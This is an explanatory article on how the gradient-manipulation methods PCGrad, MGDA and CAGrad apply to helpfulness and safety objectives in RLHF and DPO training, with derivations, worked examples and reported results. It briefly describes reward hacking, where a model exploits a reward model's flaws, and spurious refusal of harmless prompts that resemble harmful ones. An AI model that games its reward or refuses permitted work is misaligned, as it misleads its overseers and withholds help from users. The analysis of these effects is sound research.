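# Gradient-manipulation methods from multi-task learning when the objectives score the same response

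## What do gradient-manipulation methods do, and what were they built for?

Gradient-manipulation methods are rules for training one neural network on several objectives at once. The usual approach, called a weighted sum or linear scalarization, is to add the objectives up with fixed weights and improve the total. A gradient-manipulation method instead computes a separate gradient for each objective at every training step and combines the gradients by a rule that depends on their directions and lengths. The best known are PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) and CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent). All three became popular in multi-task learning, where one network learns several tasks, such as labelling the objects in a street scene and estimating how far away they are. Researchers have since tried them on language models, where the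 objectives, such as helpfulness and safety, all score the same response.

### One network, two tasks

*Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (Sener and Koltun, 2018) includes a small example of the usual arrangement. Sener and Koltun overlaid pairs of handwritten digits, one at the top left of the image and one at the bottom right, and trained a single network to identify both. Both tasks use all but the final layers, and the weights of these common layers are the shared parameters. The final layers are split into two task heads, one that produces scores for the left digit and one that produces scores for the right.

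Each task has a loss, which measures how wrong the network's answers are. The gradient of a loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Each digit's loss depends on its own head and not on the other digit's, so each head has only one gradient to follow. The shared parameters have two gradients but can take only one step at a time, so Sener and Koltun applied MGDA to them alone and trained the heads by ordinary gradient descent. Sharing parameters saves resources, but the problem doesn't require it. As *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) points out, two separate networks would also solve the problem, because each loss depends on its own output.

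The gradients g₁ and g₂ of two losses conflict when their inner product g₁·g₂, the sum of the products of their entries, is negative. This means the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so its cosine is below zero. *Recon* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows that a small step of size α against g₁ changes the second loss by about −α g₁·g₂. The step therefore lowers both losses when g₁·g₂ is positive, but raises the second when it is negative. The definition concerns one small step from one setting of the parameters, so two tasks can conflict at one moment of training and agree later.

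With two losses there is usually no single best network, because one network may be better at the left digit and another at the right. One solution dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A solution that no other dominates is Pareto optimal, and the Pareto optimal solutions form the Pareto front.

Gradients describe only how the objectives change near the current parameters, so they can't show whether a distant setting would be better on both. A point is Pareto stationary when the gradients give no direction in which a small step would improve every objective. This happens exactly when some weighted sum of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to one. For two objectives with nonzero gradients, the gradients must point in exactly opposite directions. Every Pareto optimal point is Pareto stationary, but a Pareto stationary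 point may not be Pareto optimal, just as a flat spot on a single loss curve may not be its lowest point.

### The three update rules

From here on, g₁ and g₂ are the directions that improve objectives 1 and 2. Each is the negative gradient of a loss or the gradient of a reward. The update d is the direction in which the parameters move. For a small step, objective 1 improves in proportion to g₁·d and objective 2 in proportion to g₂·d.

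PCGrad comes from Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*. If g₁·g₂ is zero or positive, it leaves the gradients alone and adds them. If g₁·g₂ is negative, it removes from each gradient the component that lies against the other:

g₁′ = g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

g₂′ = g₂ − (g₁·g₂ / ‖g₁‖²) g₁

d = g₁′ + g₂′

After the projection, g₁′ is perpendicular to g₂, and g₂′ is perpendicular to g₁. With more than two objectives, PCGrad compares each gradient with the others in random order and projects it whenever it conflicts with one of them. In some accounts, the projected gradients are averaged instead of added, which changes the length of the update but not its direction.

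Jean-Antoine Désidéri published MGDA in 2012, and Sener and Koltun adapted it to deep networks. It looks at all the mixtures of the gradients whose weights are non-negative and add up to one, and moves along the shortest:

d = α g₁ + (1 − α) g₂, with α between 0 and 1 chosen to make ‖d‖ as small as possible.

For two objectives, the shortest mixture αg₁ + (1 − α)g₂ has the closed-form weight α = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖², clipped to [0, 1]. Désidéri proved that if this mixture is zero, the point is Pareto stationary, and otherwise a small step along it improves every objective.

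Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, introduced CAGrad as a compromise between MGDA and the average gradient g₀ = (g₁ + g₂)/2. It searches a ball around g₀ for the update that is best for the worst-off objective:

maximise the smaller of g₁·d and g₂·d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

The user picks c, which sets the size of the ball. At c = 0 the rule is ordinary gradient descent on the average, and as c grows without limit its direction approaches that of MGDA. Solving for d directly is impractical because a network may have millions of parameters, so Liu and colleagues solve an equivalent problem in which the only unknowns are the weights w of the objectives. They minimise g_w·g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖g_w‖, where g_w is the mixture of gradients under those weights, and then set d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ g_w/‖g_w‖.

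The vectors g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1) illustrate how the rules differ. Their inner product is −1 and the angle between them is 135 degrees, so they conflict.

The plain sum is (0, 1). For PCGrad, ‖g₂‖² is 2, so g₁′ = (1, 0) + ½(−1, 1) = (0.5, 0.5). Since ‖g₁‖² is 1, g₂′ = (−1, 1) + (1, 0) = (0, 1). Their sum is (0.5, 1.5). For MGDA, the closed form gives α = 3/5, so the combined gradient is 0.6 g₁ + 0.4 g₂ = (0.2, 0.4). For CAGrad with c = 0.5, the average gradient is (0, 0.5) and the ball around it has radius 0.25. The best point in the ball is (0.25, 0.5), on its edge.

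| Rule | Update d | Gain for objective 1 | Gain for objective 2 | Gains if every update had length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 and 1 |
| PCGrad | (0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 and 0.63 |
| MGDA | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 and 0.45 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.25, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 and 0.45 |

Under the plain sum, objective 1 gains nothing, because the part of g₂ that opposes g₁ cancels it exactly. All three methods give objective 1 some gain. With PCGrad, objective 2 still gains 1, but the update is about 1.6 times as long as the plain sum. In the last column, which adjusts for length, the gains add up to 1 for the plain sum, 0.95 for PCGrad and 0.89 for MGDA and CAGrad. No rule can beat the plain sum on this total, because the sum of the gradients is the steepest direction for the summed objective, but the methods change how the gain is divided between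 the objectives.

MGDA gives both objectives the same gain whenever its weight α is strictly between 0 and 1. In this example, CAGrad's update points in the same direction as MGDA's but is a quarter longer. A smaller ball would keep CAGrad's update closer to the average gradient. With c = 0.2, the update is (0.1, 0.5), and the gains are 0.1 and 0.4.

### The problem behind PCGrad

Yu and colleagues hypothesized that conflict between gradients harms training when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss surface curves steeply upwards. They named these three conditions together the "tragic triad". They did not consider conflict harmful in itself, because averaging conflicting gradients should still give the correct direction for lowering the average loss.

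The larger gradient dominates the average, so the step mostly favours that task. A gradient is accurate only near the current parameters, and on a steeply curved loss surface it becomes inaccurate within a short distance. The dominating task then improves less than its gradient predicted, and the other task gets worse by more than predicted. Yu and colleagues built a two-parameter example with two tasks, in which each loss forms a deep, curved valley. Adam, a standard optimiser, reached the floor of one valley and stalled there, while Adam with PCGrad moved along the floor to where the valleys meet. Liu and colleagues modified this example and ran each method from five starting points. Gradient descent got stuck in two of the five runs, while MGDA, PCGrad and CAGrad reached the Pareto front in all of them.

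A theorem in the PCGrad paper restates the triad as conditions under which a single PCGrad step leaves the summed loss no higher than a plain gradient step would. The gradients must conflict strongly enough, given how much their magnitudes differ, that the cosine of the angle between them is at most −2‖g₁‖‖g₂‖ / (‖g₁‖² + ‖g₂‖²). The curvature along the plain gradient and the step size must each also exceed a threshold.

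The example pair fails the condition on the angle. Its cosine is −0.71, but the bound is −0.94 because the gradients' lengths, 1 and 1.41, are so similar. At 135 degrees, one gradient would have to be at least 2.4 times as long as the other. The bounds in the proof also imply that a plain gradient step long enough to meet the condition on step size does not lower the summed loss. The theorem therefore covers a situation in which ordinary gradient descent overshoots, and a smaller step would be another remedy. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so PCGrad can also do better in other cases. Yu and colleagues offer evidence that the triad occurs in practice. They followed the first 100 iterations of training on two simulated robot tasks, reaching for a point and pressing a button. Curvature stayed high throughout, and the condition on the angle held in most of the conflicting steps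 until the network began to solve the second task.

Their convergence theorem covers two tasks with convex losses, meaning bowl-shaped surfaces without false minima. If the gradient of the summed loss changes at a bounded rate L and the step size t is at most 1/L, then every conflicting step lowers the summed loss by at least

½ t (1 − cos²φ) ‖g₁ + g₂‖²,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. PCGrad therefore ends in one of two places: at the minimum of the summed loss, or at a point where cos φ = −1. There the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the factor in brackets is zero and the guaranteed progress vanishes.

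If g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−3, 0), the gradients point in opposite directions, so PCGrad's projection removes both and its update is zero. The plain sum is (−2, 0), and following it would still lower the summed loss at the expense of objective 1. MGDA also stops, because ¾g₁ + ¼g₂ = 0, which makes the point Pareto stationary. Such a point can lie anywhere on the Pareto front, including far from the minimum of the summed loss.

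Yu and colleagues answer that a cosine of exactly −1 is unlikely because training estimates gradients from small random batches of data. They concede that convergence could be slow when the cosine stays near −1, but report that they did not see this happen. Liu and colleagues treat the exception as the main flaw in the older methods, because PCGrad and MGDA may stop at any Pareto stationary point, with no control over which one. CAGrad with c below 1 stops at such a point only if the gradient of the average loss is also zero there, and Liu and colleagues prove that it converges to a stationary point of the average loss. On the opposed pair with c = 0.5, it moves by (−0.5, 0), half the average gradient.

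### Results from 2018 to 2021

On the two-digit task, Sener and Koltun's separate networks correctly classified 97.23% of the left digits and 95.90% of the right ones. A single network with equal weights scored 96.46% and 94.99%, and none of the fixed weights they tried matched the separate networks. MGDA reached 97.26% and 95.90%. On CelebA, a set of 200,000 face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, the average error was 8.77% for separate networks, 9.62% for equal weights and 8.25% for MGDA. MGDA is computationally demanding because it needs a gradient for every task. Sener and Koltun cut training on the 40 attributes from 430 hours to 16 by using gradients with respect to the shared layers' output instead of their parameters.

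Two years later Yu and colleagues reran that code on CelebA and got an error of 8.95%, compared with 8.69% for PCGrad. Their most striking results came from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad learned all 10 tasks in the smaller set and about 70% of the 50 in the larger one. Without PCGrad, a single network learned fewer than half the tasks in either set, whether or not it had a separate head for each task. Training a separate network for each task eventually matched PCGrad, but needed about 2 million more samples on the smaller set and 15 million more on the larger.

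Liu and colleagues then compared the methods on indoor scenes (NYU-v2), street scenes (Cityscapes) and Meta-World. For the image tasks, they report how much worse each method performs than separate networks trained on one task each, averaged over the quality measures.

| Method | NYU-v2, average drop | Cityscapes, average drop | Meta-World, 10 tasks, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 5.59% | 22.60% | 0.49 |
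| PCGrad | 3.97% | 18.29% | 0.72 |
| MGDA | 1.38% | 44.14% | – |
| CAGrad | 0.20% | 11.64% | 0.83 |
| Separate networks | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |

MGDA's results are erratic, which may be because the shortest mixture lies close to the shortest gradient, so an objective with a small gradient dominates the update. If g₁ in the example shrinks to a tenth of its length, MGDA gives it 95% of the weight. Liu and colleagues found a severe case in image classification with 500 labelled pictures and two auxiliary objectives. Accuracy was 67.05% with the weighted losses alone, 68.25% with CAGrad and 49.27% with MGDA, which largely neglected the main task.

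The task weights also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used learned weights instead of equal ones on NYU-v2, the performance drop relative to separate networks shrank from 5.59% to 0.75% without any gradient manipulation, a bigger improvement than PCGrad had brought. With the same learned weights, the drop was 1.04% for PCGrad, while CAGrad at c = 0.4 outperformed separate networks by 1.59%. In 2023, Shi and colleagues measured errors on CelebA of 8.33% for plain joint training, 8.31% for CAGrad and 8.64% for PCGrad. Later work disputes whether the methods beat a well-tuned weighted sum at all.

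### The objectives used to align language models

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. It does this one token at a time, using the softmax function to turn output scores, called logits, into probabilities. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from a model that can already follow instructions, the reference model π₀. People compare pairs of its responses, and a second network, the reward model, is trained on these comparisons to give each response a score r(x, y). The training usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. Equal scores therefore give a probability of one half.

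Training then adjusts the model to

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

over prompts and over responses that the model itself generates. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) under the model in training. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away. The penalty is there because a learned reward is only a stand-in for human judgement: a model that strays far from the reference can find responses that exploit the flaws of the reward model, the failure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses under the name of reward hacking. Generated text is discrete, so the average reward has no gradient that ordinary backpropagation could deliver. Reinforcement learning algorithms, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimate one from sampled responses.

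If the model could take on any distribution over responses, this objective would have an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best model reweights the reference model by the exponential of the reward. With β = 0.5, a response whose reward is higher by 1 than another's sees its odds against that other response multiplied by e², about 7.4. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000. For two reward models, a weighted sum puts w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ in the place of r.

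Direct preference optimization (DPO) reads the same equation backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. No separate reward model is necessary, and a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻ has the loss

−log σ(βm), with m = log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)).

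The margin m measures how much further the model has shifted from the reference towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The symbol β is the coefficient of a penalty in the RLHF objective, but it scales the margin in the DPO loss (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

The improvement direction for one pair is

βσ(−βm) · [∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A step along it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is one half at the start, when the model still equals its reference. It falls to 0.12 once βm has reached 2, and rises to 0.88 if the model has moved the wrong way by the same amount, so the pairs that the model orders wrongly weigh most. Helpfulness pairs yield one such direction and safety pairs another. These can take the places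 of g₁ and g₂ in the rules of PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad, and so can the gradients of two rewards in RLHF, although neither objective has a task head and both share every parameter up to the output logits.

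## What changes when two objectives score the same response?

When two objectives score the same output, there can be a trade-off that no network can avoid. For example, if one squared-error loss has a target of 0 and the other has a target of 1, no single output can bring both losses to zero, but a network with a separate head for each task can. Suppose the input is 1, the shared weight is w and the head weights are a₁ and a₂, so the outputs are f₁ = a₁w and f₂ = a₂w. The losses are f₁² and (f₂ − 1)², and setting w = 1, a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 1 brings both to zero.

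Now suppose the network has only one output f, and the losses are f² and (f − 1)². Their sum has a minimum of ½, at f = ½. Between 0 and 1, moving f in either direction lowers one loss and raises the other, so every value in that range is Pareto optimal. Weights of 1 − c and c on the two losses put the minimum at f = c, so changing the weights only selects a different compromise. A larger network doesn't help, because it still produces one number for this input.

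The single output has an output-level conflict, which is a trade-off that would remain even if the model could produce any output for each input (for a language model, any distribution over responses to each prompt). A parameter-level conflict is interference that exists only because the model stores different behaviours in the same weights. Both definitions concern which solutions exist, whereas gradient conflict concerns one small step. For example, the two-headed network has a gradient conflict at w = 1 and a₁ = a₂ = ½, where both outputs are ½. The first loss falls if w shrinks, while the second falls if w grows. This conflict is temporary because the heads can still move to the solution where both losses are zero.

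### How much capacity separate heads need

*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a linear network with a shared layer of width q and k regression tasks, each with its own head. If q is at least k, every task can reach its lowest possible loss at the same time. The Pareto front is then a single point, and a weighted sum reaches it with any weights. If q is smaller than k, the layer is too narrow for all the tasks to reach their lowest loss together, and a trade-off remains.

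They also proved that a network with nk hidden ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative, can reach zero training loss on all k tasks with n training examples. The proof uses an earlier theorem that n such units can fit any n labels. It gives each task its own block of n units, and each task's head puts zero weight on the other tasks' blocks.

This construction needs a separate head for each task. With only one output, a network can't meet both objectives if they set different targets for the same input. The earlier theorem still helps when the inputs differ, since one wide network can output 0 for one input and 1 for another, even if the targets come from different objectives. Adding capacity to a language model can therefore remove interference between behaviours on different prompts, but it can't satisfy incompatible targets for the same prompt.

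Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations*, measured how capacity affects training accuracy in small networks with one shared hidden layer and a head for each task. They trained these networks on four pairs of tasks, using 100 random seeds at each width from 1 to 20 hidden units. With two units, one pair reached 100% on both tasks, but another averaged 76% on each. With four units, the harder pair averaged 98%, and from seven units up, every head reached 100% in every run. Training accuracy shows that a common solution exists, but not that it works on new examples.

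### From output gradients to parameter gradients

The chain rule separates the effect of the objectives from the effect of the network. Let z be the list of the network's outputs on all training inputs. The Jacobian J has one row for each output and one column for each parameter, and each entry is the rate at which that output changes with that parameter. Let uᵢ be the direction in which the outputs should move to improve objective i fastest. The corresponding direction for the parameters is

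gᵢ = Jᵀuᵢ,

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NTKMTL*, split the Jacobian by task, with J₁ for the outputs of the first head and J₂ for those of the second. They define the matrices Kᵢⱼ = JᵢJⱼᵀ and arrange them as blocks of one large matrix, an extended neural tangent kernel. Each entry measures how strongly a parameter step that raises one output also moves another. Qin and colleagues use the kernel to estimate how fast each task learns and to set the task weights. The same blocks also give the inner product of two tasks' gradients:

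g₁·g₂ = u₁ᵀJ₁J₂ᵀu₂ = u₁ᵀK₁₂u₂.

This formula and the single-output version below are direct calculations from the chain rule, not theorems from that paper.

With separate heads, u₁ and u₂ refer to different outputs. As vectors over all the outputs, they are (u₁, 0) and (0, u₂), which are always perpendicular, so a conflict can come only from K₁₂. K₁₂ is zero if the tasks share no weights. In the two-headed example, K₁₂ = a₁a₂. At a₁ = a₂ = ½, K₁₂ is ¼ and the output directions are −1 and 1, so the gradients' inner product is −¼. Once a₁ reaches 0, K₁₂ and the conflict both disappear.

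When both objectives score the same outputs, u₁ and u₂ lie in the same space and there is only one Jacobian:

g₁·g₂ = u₁ᵀKu₂, with K = JJᵀ.

The output directions can now conflict before the network's weights are involved. The matrix K determines what happens to that conflict in the parameters. K is positive semi-definite, so uᵀKu is never negative.

Suppose two prompts, A and B, each have two possible responses. The softmax depends only on the difference between the two responses' logits, so each prompt has one output that matters. Let K have ones on its diagonal and a number k in the other two places. Raising the difference on one prompt also raises it on the other if k is positive, and lowers it if k is negative.

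| Effect of K | u₁ | u₂ | u₁·u₂ | k | u₁ᵀKu₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creates a conflict | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 4 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Hides a conflict | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Preserves a conflict | (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −4 | 0 | −4 |

In the top row, both objectives improve when both differences grow. A step along g₁ changes the differences by Ku₁ = (1.1, −0.8), because raising the difference on prompt A lowers it on prompt B. Objective 2 depends more on prompt B, so it gets worse. The shared weights cause this conflict, and separate weights for the two prompts would remove it.

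In the middle row, the objectives favour opposite changes on both prompts. But a weight update for one prompt affects the other so strongly that a step along g₁ changes the differences by (1.1, 0.8). Objective 2 gains more on prompt B than it loses on prompt A, so the parameter gradients have a positive inner product. The objectives still conflict on each prompt, and their gradients would conflict too if the model learned to treat the prompts separately.

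If u₂ = −cu₁ for some positive c, then g₂ = −cg₁ for every Jacobian, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions whatever K is, unless both vanish. With one prompt and two responses, K is a single non-negative number, so it can't reverse the sign of the inner product.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break down the effect of a training step in a similar way to study how learning one example changes a language model's predictions on others. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) treats the gradient of the DPO loss at the logits as a separate factor. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies the approach to DPO and to group relative policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. If two objectives rank a DPO pair in opposite order, the preferred and rejected responses swap places, so the objectives' gradients point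 in exactly opposite directions, both at the logits and in the parameters.

The decomposition also shows when training can stall. If some mixture αu₁ + (1 − α)u₂ is zero, the same mixture of g₁ and g₂ is zero, so the point is Pareto stationary for any network. Sener and Koltun proved a related inequality for the layer where the heads begin: the length of the combined parameter gradient is at most the norm of a Jacobian times the length of the combined gradient at that layer. If K is invertible, which requires at least as many parameters as outputs, Jᵀ can't map a nonzero mixture to zero, so the parameters are Pareto stationary only where the outputs are. A smaller network can also stall at points where its outputs could still improve on both objectives.

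### The gradient of expected reward

For a language model, we can conveniently give every complete response y its own logit, z(y) = log π(y), which is the sum of the log-probabilities of y's tokens. Applying the softmax to these logits returns the original probabilities. The token-by-token computation then becomes part of J.

The expected reward for one prompt is E[r], the sum of π(y)r(y) over all responses. Raising z(y) increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and decreases the probability of every other response y′ at the rate π(y)π(y′). Multiplying these rates by the rewards and adding them up gives

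∂E[r]/∂z(y) = π(y)(r(y) − E[r]).

The bracket is the advantage A(y), the amount by which the response's reward exceeds the model's current average. Training on the reward alone raises the logits of responses with positive advantages and lowers the others. For two rewards,

u₁·u₂ = Σ π(y)² A₁(y)A₂(y).

A response lowers this sum only if its two advantages have opposite signs. The gradients conflict at the logits if such responses outweigh those whose advantages have the same sign. Because the formula squares the probabilities, responses that the model rarely gives add little to the sum.

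In the following example, the model can answer a risky question directly, answer it carefully, or refuse. Each objective's average reward is 1.2.

| Response | Probability | Helpfulness reward | Safety reward | Helpfulness advantage | Safety advantage | Contribution to u₁·u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.45 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.2 | −0.194 |
| Careful answer | 0.10 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.032 |
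| Refusal | 0.45 | 0 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.8 | −0.194 |

The contributions sum to −0.356, and the angle between the gradients is about 142 degrees. The model mostly chooses between answering directly and refusing, and the helpfulness and safety objectives push that choice in opposite directions.

### A shared output with a common optimum

Despite this strong gradient conflict, the careful answer has the highest reward on both objectives, 3 on each. Even the plain sum of the gradients moves the model toward that answer. It changes the three logits in proportion to (−0.18, 0.36, −0.18), and a small step in that direction improves both objectives equally. Sharing an output therefore doesn't by itself imply a trade-off. The squared-error example would also have no trade-off if both targets were 1, because f = 1 would bring both losses to zero.

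An expected reward is highest when the model gives only responses with the top reward, so two expected rewards have an output-level conflict on a prompt exactly when no response is best on both. The angle between the gradients at one point in training can't show whether there is such a conflict. Suppose three equally likely responses have helpfulness rewards of 3, 2 and 0 and safety rewards of 2, 3 and 0. The gradients agree, mainly because both make the third response less likely. Once the model no longer gives that response, the expected helpfulness reward can rise only if the first response becomes more likely, which lowers the expected safety reward.

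A penalty for moving away from the reference model makes the condition for avoiding conflict stricter. If each objective includes its own KL penalty with the same β, the formula behind DPO gives a best model for each, and the two models match only if r₁ − r₂ is the same for every response. The careful-answer example doesn't meet this condition. With equal reference probabilities and β = 0.5, both best models give the careful answer 88% of the time, but most of the remaining probability goes to the direct answer under the helpfulness objective and to refusal under the safety objective. With β = 0.1, both give the careful answer more than 99.99% of the time. Penalised objectives can therefore conflict slightly at the output level even when their rewards share a best response.

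### Splitting the layers where gradients conflict

If shared weights cause the interference, giving the tasks separate weights should reduce it. Shi and colleagues based their method, Recon, on this idea. They train a network for a while and record how often the tasks' gradients conflict in each shared layer, counting only conflicts above a chosen severity. They then give each task its own copy of the layers with the most conflicts and retrain the network from scratch.

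The inner product of two gradients is the sum of their inner products in each layer. A layer split into two copies adds nothing to this sum, because each copy affects only one task's output. Recon therefore removes the parts of K₁₂ that produced the most conflict. Shi and colleagues also prove that, if the tasks' gradients conflict in the split layers, a single small step lowers the total loss more after the split than before it.

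In a test on images that each combine an item of clothing with a handwritten digit, the cosine between the tasks' gradients fell below −0.01 in 12.6% of cases under ordinary joint training. Recon cut this to 3.8%. PCGrad reduced the number of such conflicts by only 4% and MGDA by 8%, while CAGrad left it almost unchanged. Those three methods change the update step and not the network, so a similar number of conflicts doesn't mean that they failed. But Recon also improved accuracy, from 97.42% to 98.13% on one task and from 88.82% to 89.26% on the other. It copied only 1.4% of the shared parameters, so the model grew from 42.8 to 43.4 megabytes, compared with 85.6 for two separate networks.

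The choice of layers mattered. When Shi and colleagues split the same number of randomly chosen layers, conflicts became 53% more common than under joint training. In one run with CAGrad, accuracy on the second task dropped to 64% with the random layers, compared with 90% with the layers Recon selected. Across five datasets, Recon made between 0.3% and 12.8% of the shared parameters task-specific.

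Language models trained for alignment may have similar interference in their weights. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The combined models often did worse than the models trained on one objective. Neurons that promoted one behaviour often suppressed the other, and a substantial fraction of the neurons served both. These results are consistent with a conflict in the parameters but don't establish one, because reward models usually give a single score, which can't rank the same two responses in opposite orders.

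Recon's remedy works because a multi-task network is supposed to produce several outputs. If helpfulness and safety each had their own copy of a language model's layers, the model would produce two distributions over responses to the same prompt. The user needs one response, so the system would still have to choose one distribution or mix the two.

Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, built a language model of this kind, with one shared body and a separate output layer for each objective. They trained each output layer with DPO on its own preference pairs. Each output layer therefore receives gradients from only one objective, but the shared body still receives gradients from all of them. To write a response, the model computes a weighted sum of the output layers' logits, using chosen weights, and applies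 the softmax.

If every output layer reached its own optimum, the formula for the best penalised model would give each layer's response logits as log π₀(y) + rᵢ(y)/β, up to a constant. Mixing these logits with weights wᵢ that add up to one gives log π₀(y) + Σ wᵢrᵢ(y)/β, which is exactly the solution for the weighted sum of the rewards. Shen and colleagues mix the logits token by token, so their model matches this solution only approximately. Separate output layers let the user choose the weights after training, but the objectives still trade off against each other.

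They also examined data in which the labels for helpfulness and honesty disagree. Reward models scored the responses:

| Model | Helpfulness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.580 | 0.304 |
| One output layer, pooled pairs | 0.340 | 0.073 |
| One output layer, weighted objectives | 0.613 | 0.339 |
| Helpfulness output layer | 0.620 | 0.350 |
| Honesty output layer | 0.605 | 0.360 |
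| Equal mix of output layers | 0.612 | 0.353 |

Pooling the contradictory pairs in ordinary DPO did serious damage, but a single output layer trained on weighted objectives came close to the equal mix. Each specialised layer scored highest on its own objective, and the mix fell between them on both, as expected when the disagreement lies in the response itself. However, the specialised layers differed by only 0.015 and 0.010, and the original model's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.007 between runs. On the full data, the equal mix beat every specialised layer on helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, which a pure trade-off between the layers would not produce.

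## Which conflicts between helpfulness and safety lie in the response itself?

A conflict between objectives is output-level if they still trade off when the model can choose any distribution over responses for each prompt separately.

Two expected rewards, one for helpfulness and one for safety, conflict unless every prompt has a response that is best on both. If an objective never scores responses to a prompt, every response to that prompt counts as best on that objective. The three cases below leave out the KL penalty.

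### Three cases

Suppose a developer trains helpfulness only on harmless prompts and safety only on harmful ones. Prompt A asks how to kill a stuck process on a Linux computer, and prompt B asks how to kill a neighbour. A model that could treat each prompt separately would satisfy both objectives by answering A and refusing B, so there is no output-level conflict.

A real model uses the same weights for both prompts, and the prompts are similar, so training it to refuse B can also make it more likely to refuse A. Let the output for each prompt be the logit of refusing minus the logit of answering. Helpfulness then has the output direction u₁ = (−1, 0) and safety has u₂ = (0, 1), which are perpendicular. But if the matrix K has ones on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, the inner product of the parameter gradients is u₁ᵀKu₂ = −0.9. A safety step that raises the output for B by 1 also raises the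 output for A by 0.9. The plain sum of the gradients still moves both outputs in the right direction, but only by 0.1 each, compared with 1 each if the prompts didn't affect one another. Training is slow until the model learns to tell the prompts apart. Of the three cases, this parameter-level conflict is the closest to multi-task learning with separate heads.

In the second case, both objectives score the same prompt, but one response can satisfy both. Suppose a user asks how to lose ten kilos in a month. A starvation diet would answer the question dangerously, and a refusal would be safe but useless. A reply that explains why the target is risky and sets out a realistic plan could score highest on both objectives. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) allows for such replies by judging a question and its answer together, so that the pair counts as harmless if the answer neutralises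 the question's risk.

As in the earlier example with the careful answer, the gradients may conflict strongly until the model finds the third response. This can take a long time in RLHF if the model rarely produces that response, and a fixed DPO dataset may not contain it.

The third case is a dual-use request, meaning one with both legitimate and harmful uses. A user asks how to open a door lock without the key, and the model can't tell whether the user is locked out or planning a burglary. Illustrative scores might look like this:

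| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 3 | 0 |
| General explanation, with advice to call a locksmith | 2 | 2 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 |

Only the instructions score 3 on helpfulness, and only the refusal scores 3 on safety. The general explanation scores 2 on both. Choosing between the instructions and the refusal at random averages 1.5 on both, which is worse than the general explanation. Of the three cases, only this one is a full output-level conflict. The honest user and the burglar send the same prompt, so they get the same distribution over responses. If the conversation contained reliable evidence that the user was a locksmith, the instructions would become safer and might be best on both objectives.

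The test result also depends on how the developer defines the objectives. Ji and colleagues define helpfulness independently of harm. In their example, a user asks how to make methamphetamine, and detailed, accurate instructions count as both helpful and extremely harmful. Under that definition, even a plainly harmful request has an output-level conflict. The conflict would disappear if the developer scored helpfulness only on harmless prompts, as in the first case.

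### What the preference datasets contain

Trials of gradient-manipulation methods on helpfulness and safety draw on three public datasets, which attach their labels in different ways.

| Dataset | Prompts | Comparisons | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations with crowdworkers | About 160,000 | Helpfulness on one part, harmlessness on the other |
| BeaverTails | 16,851, from attempts to provoke harmful answers | 361,903 | Both on the same pair |
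| PKU-SafeRLHF | 44,600, mostly written by language models | 166,800 | Both on the same pair, along with a combined preference |

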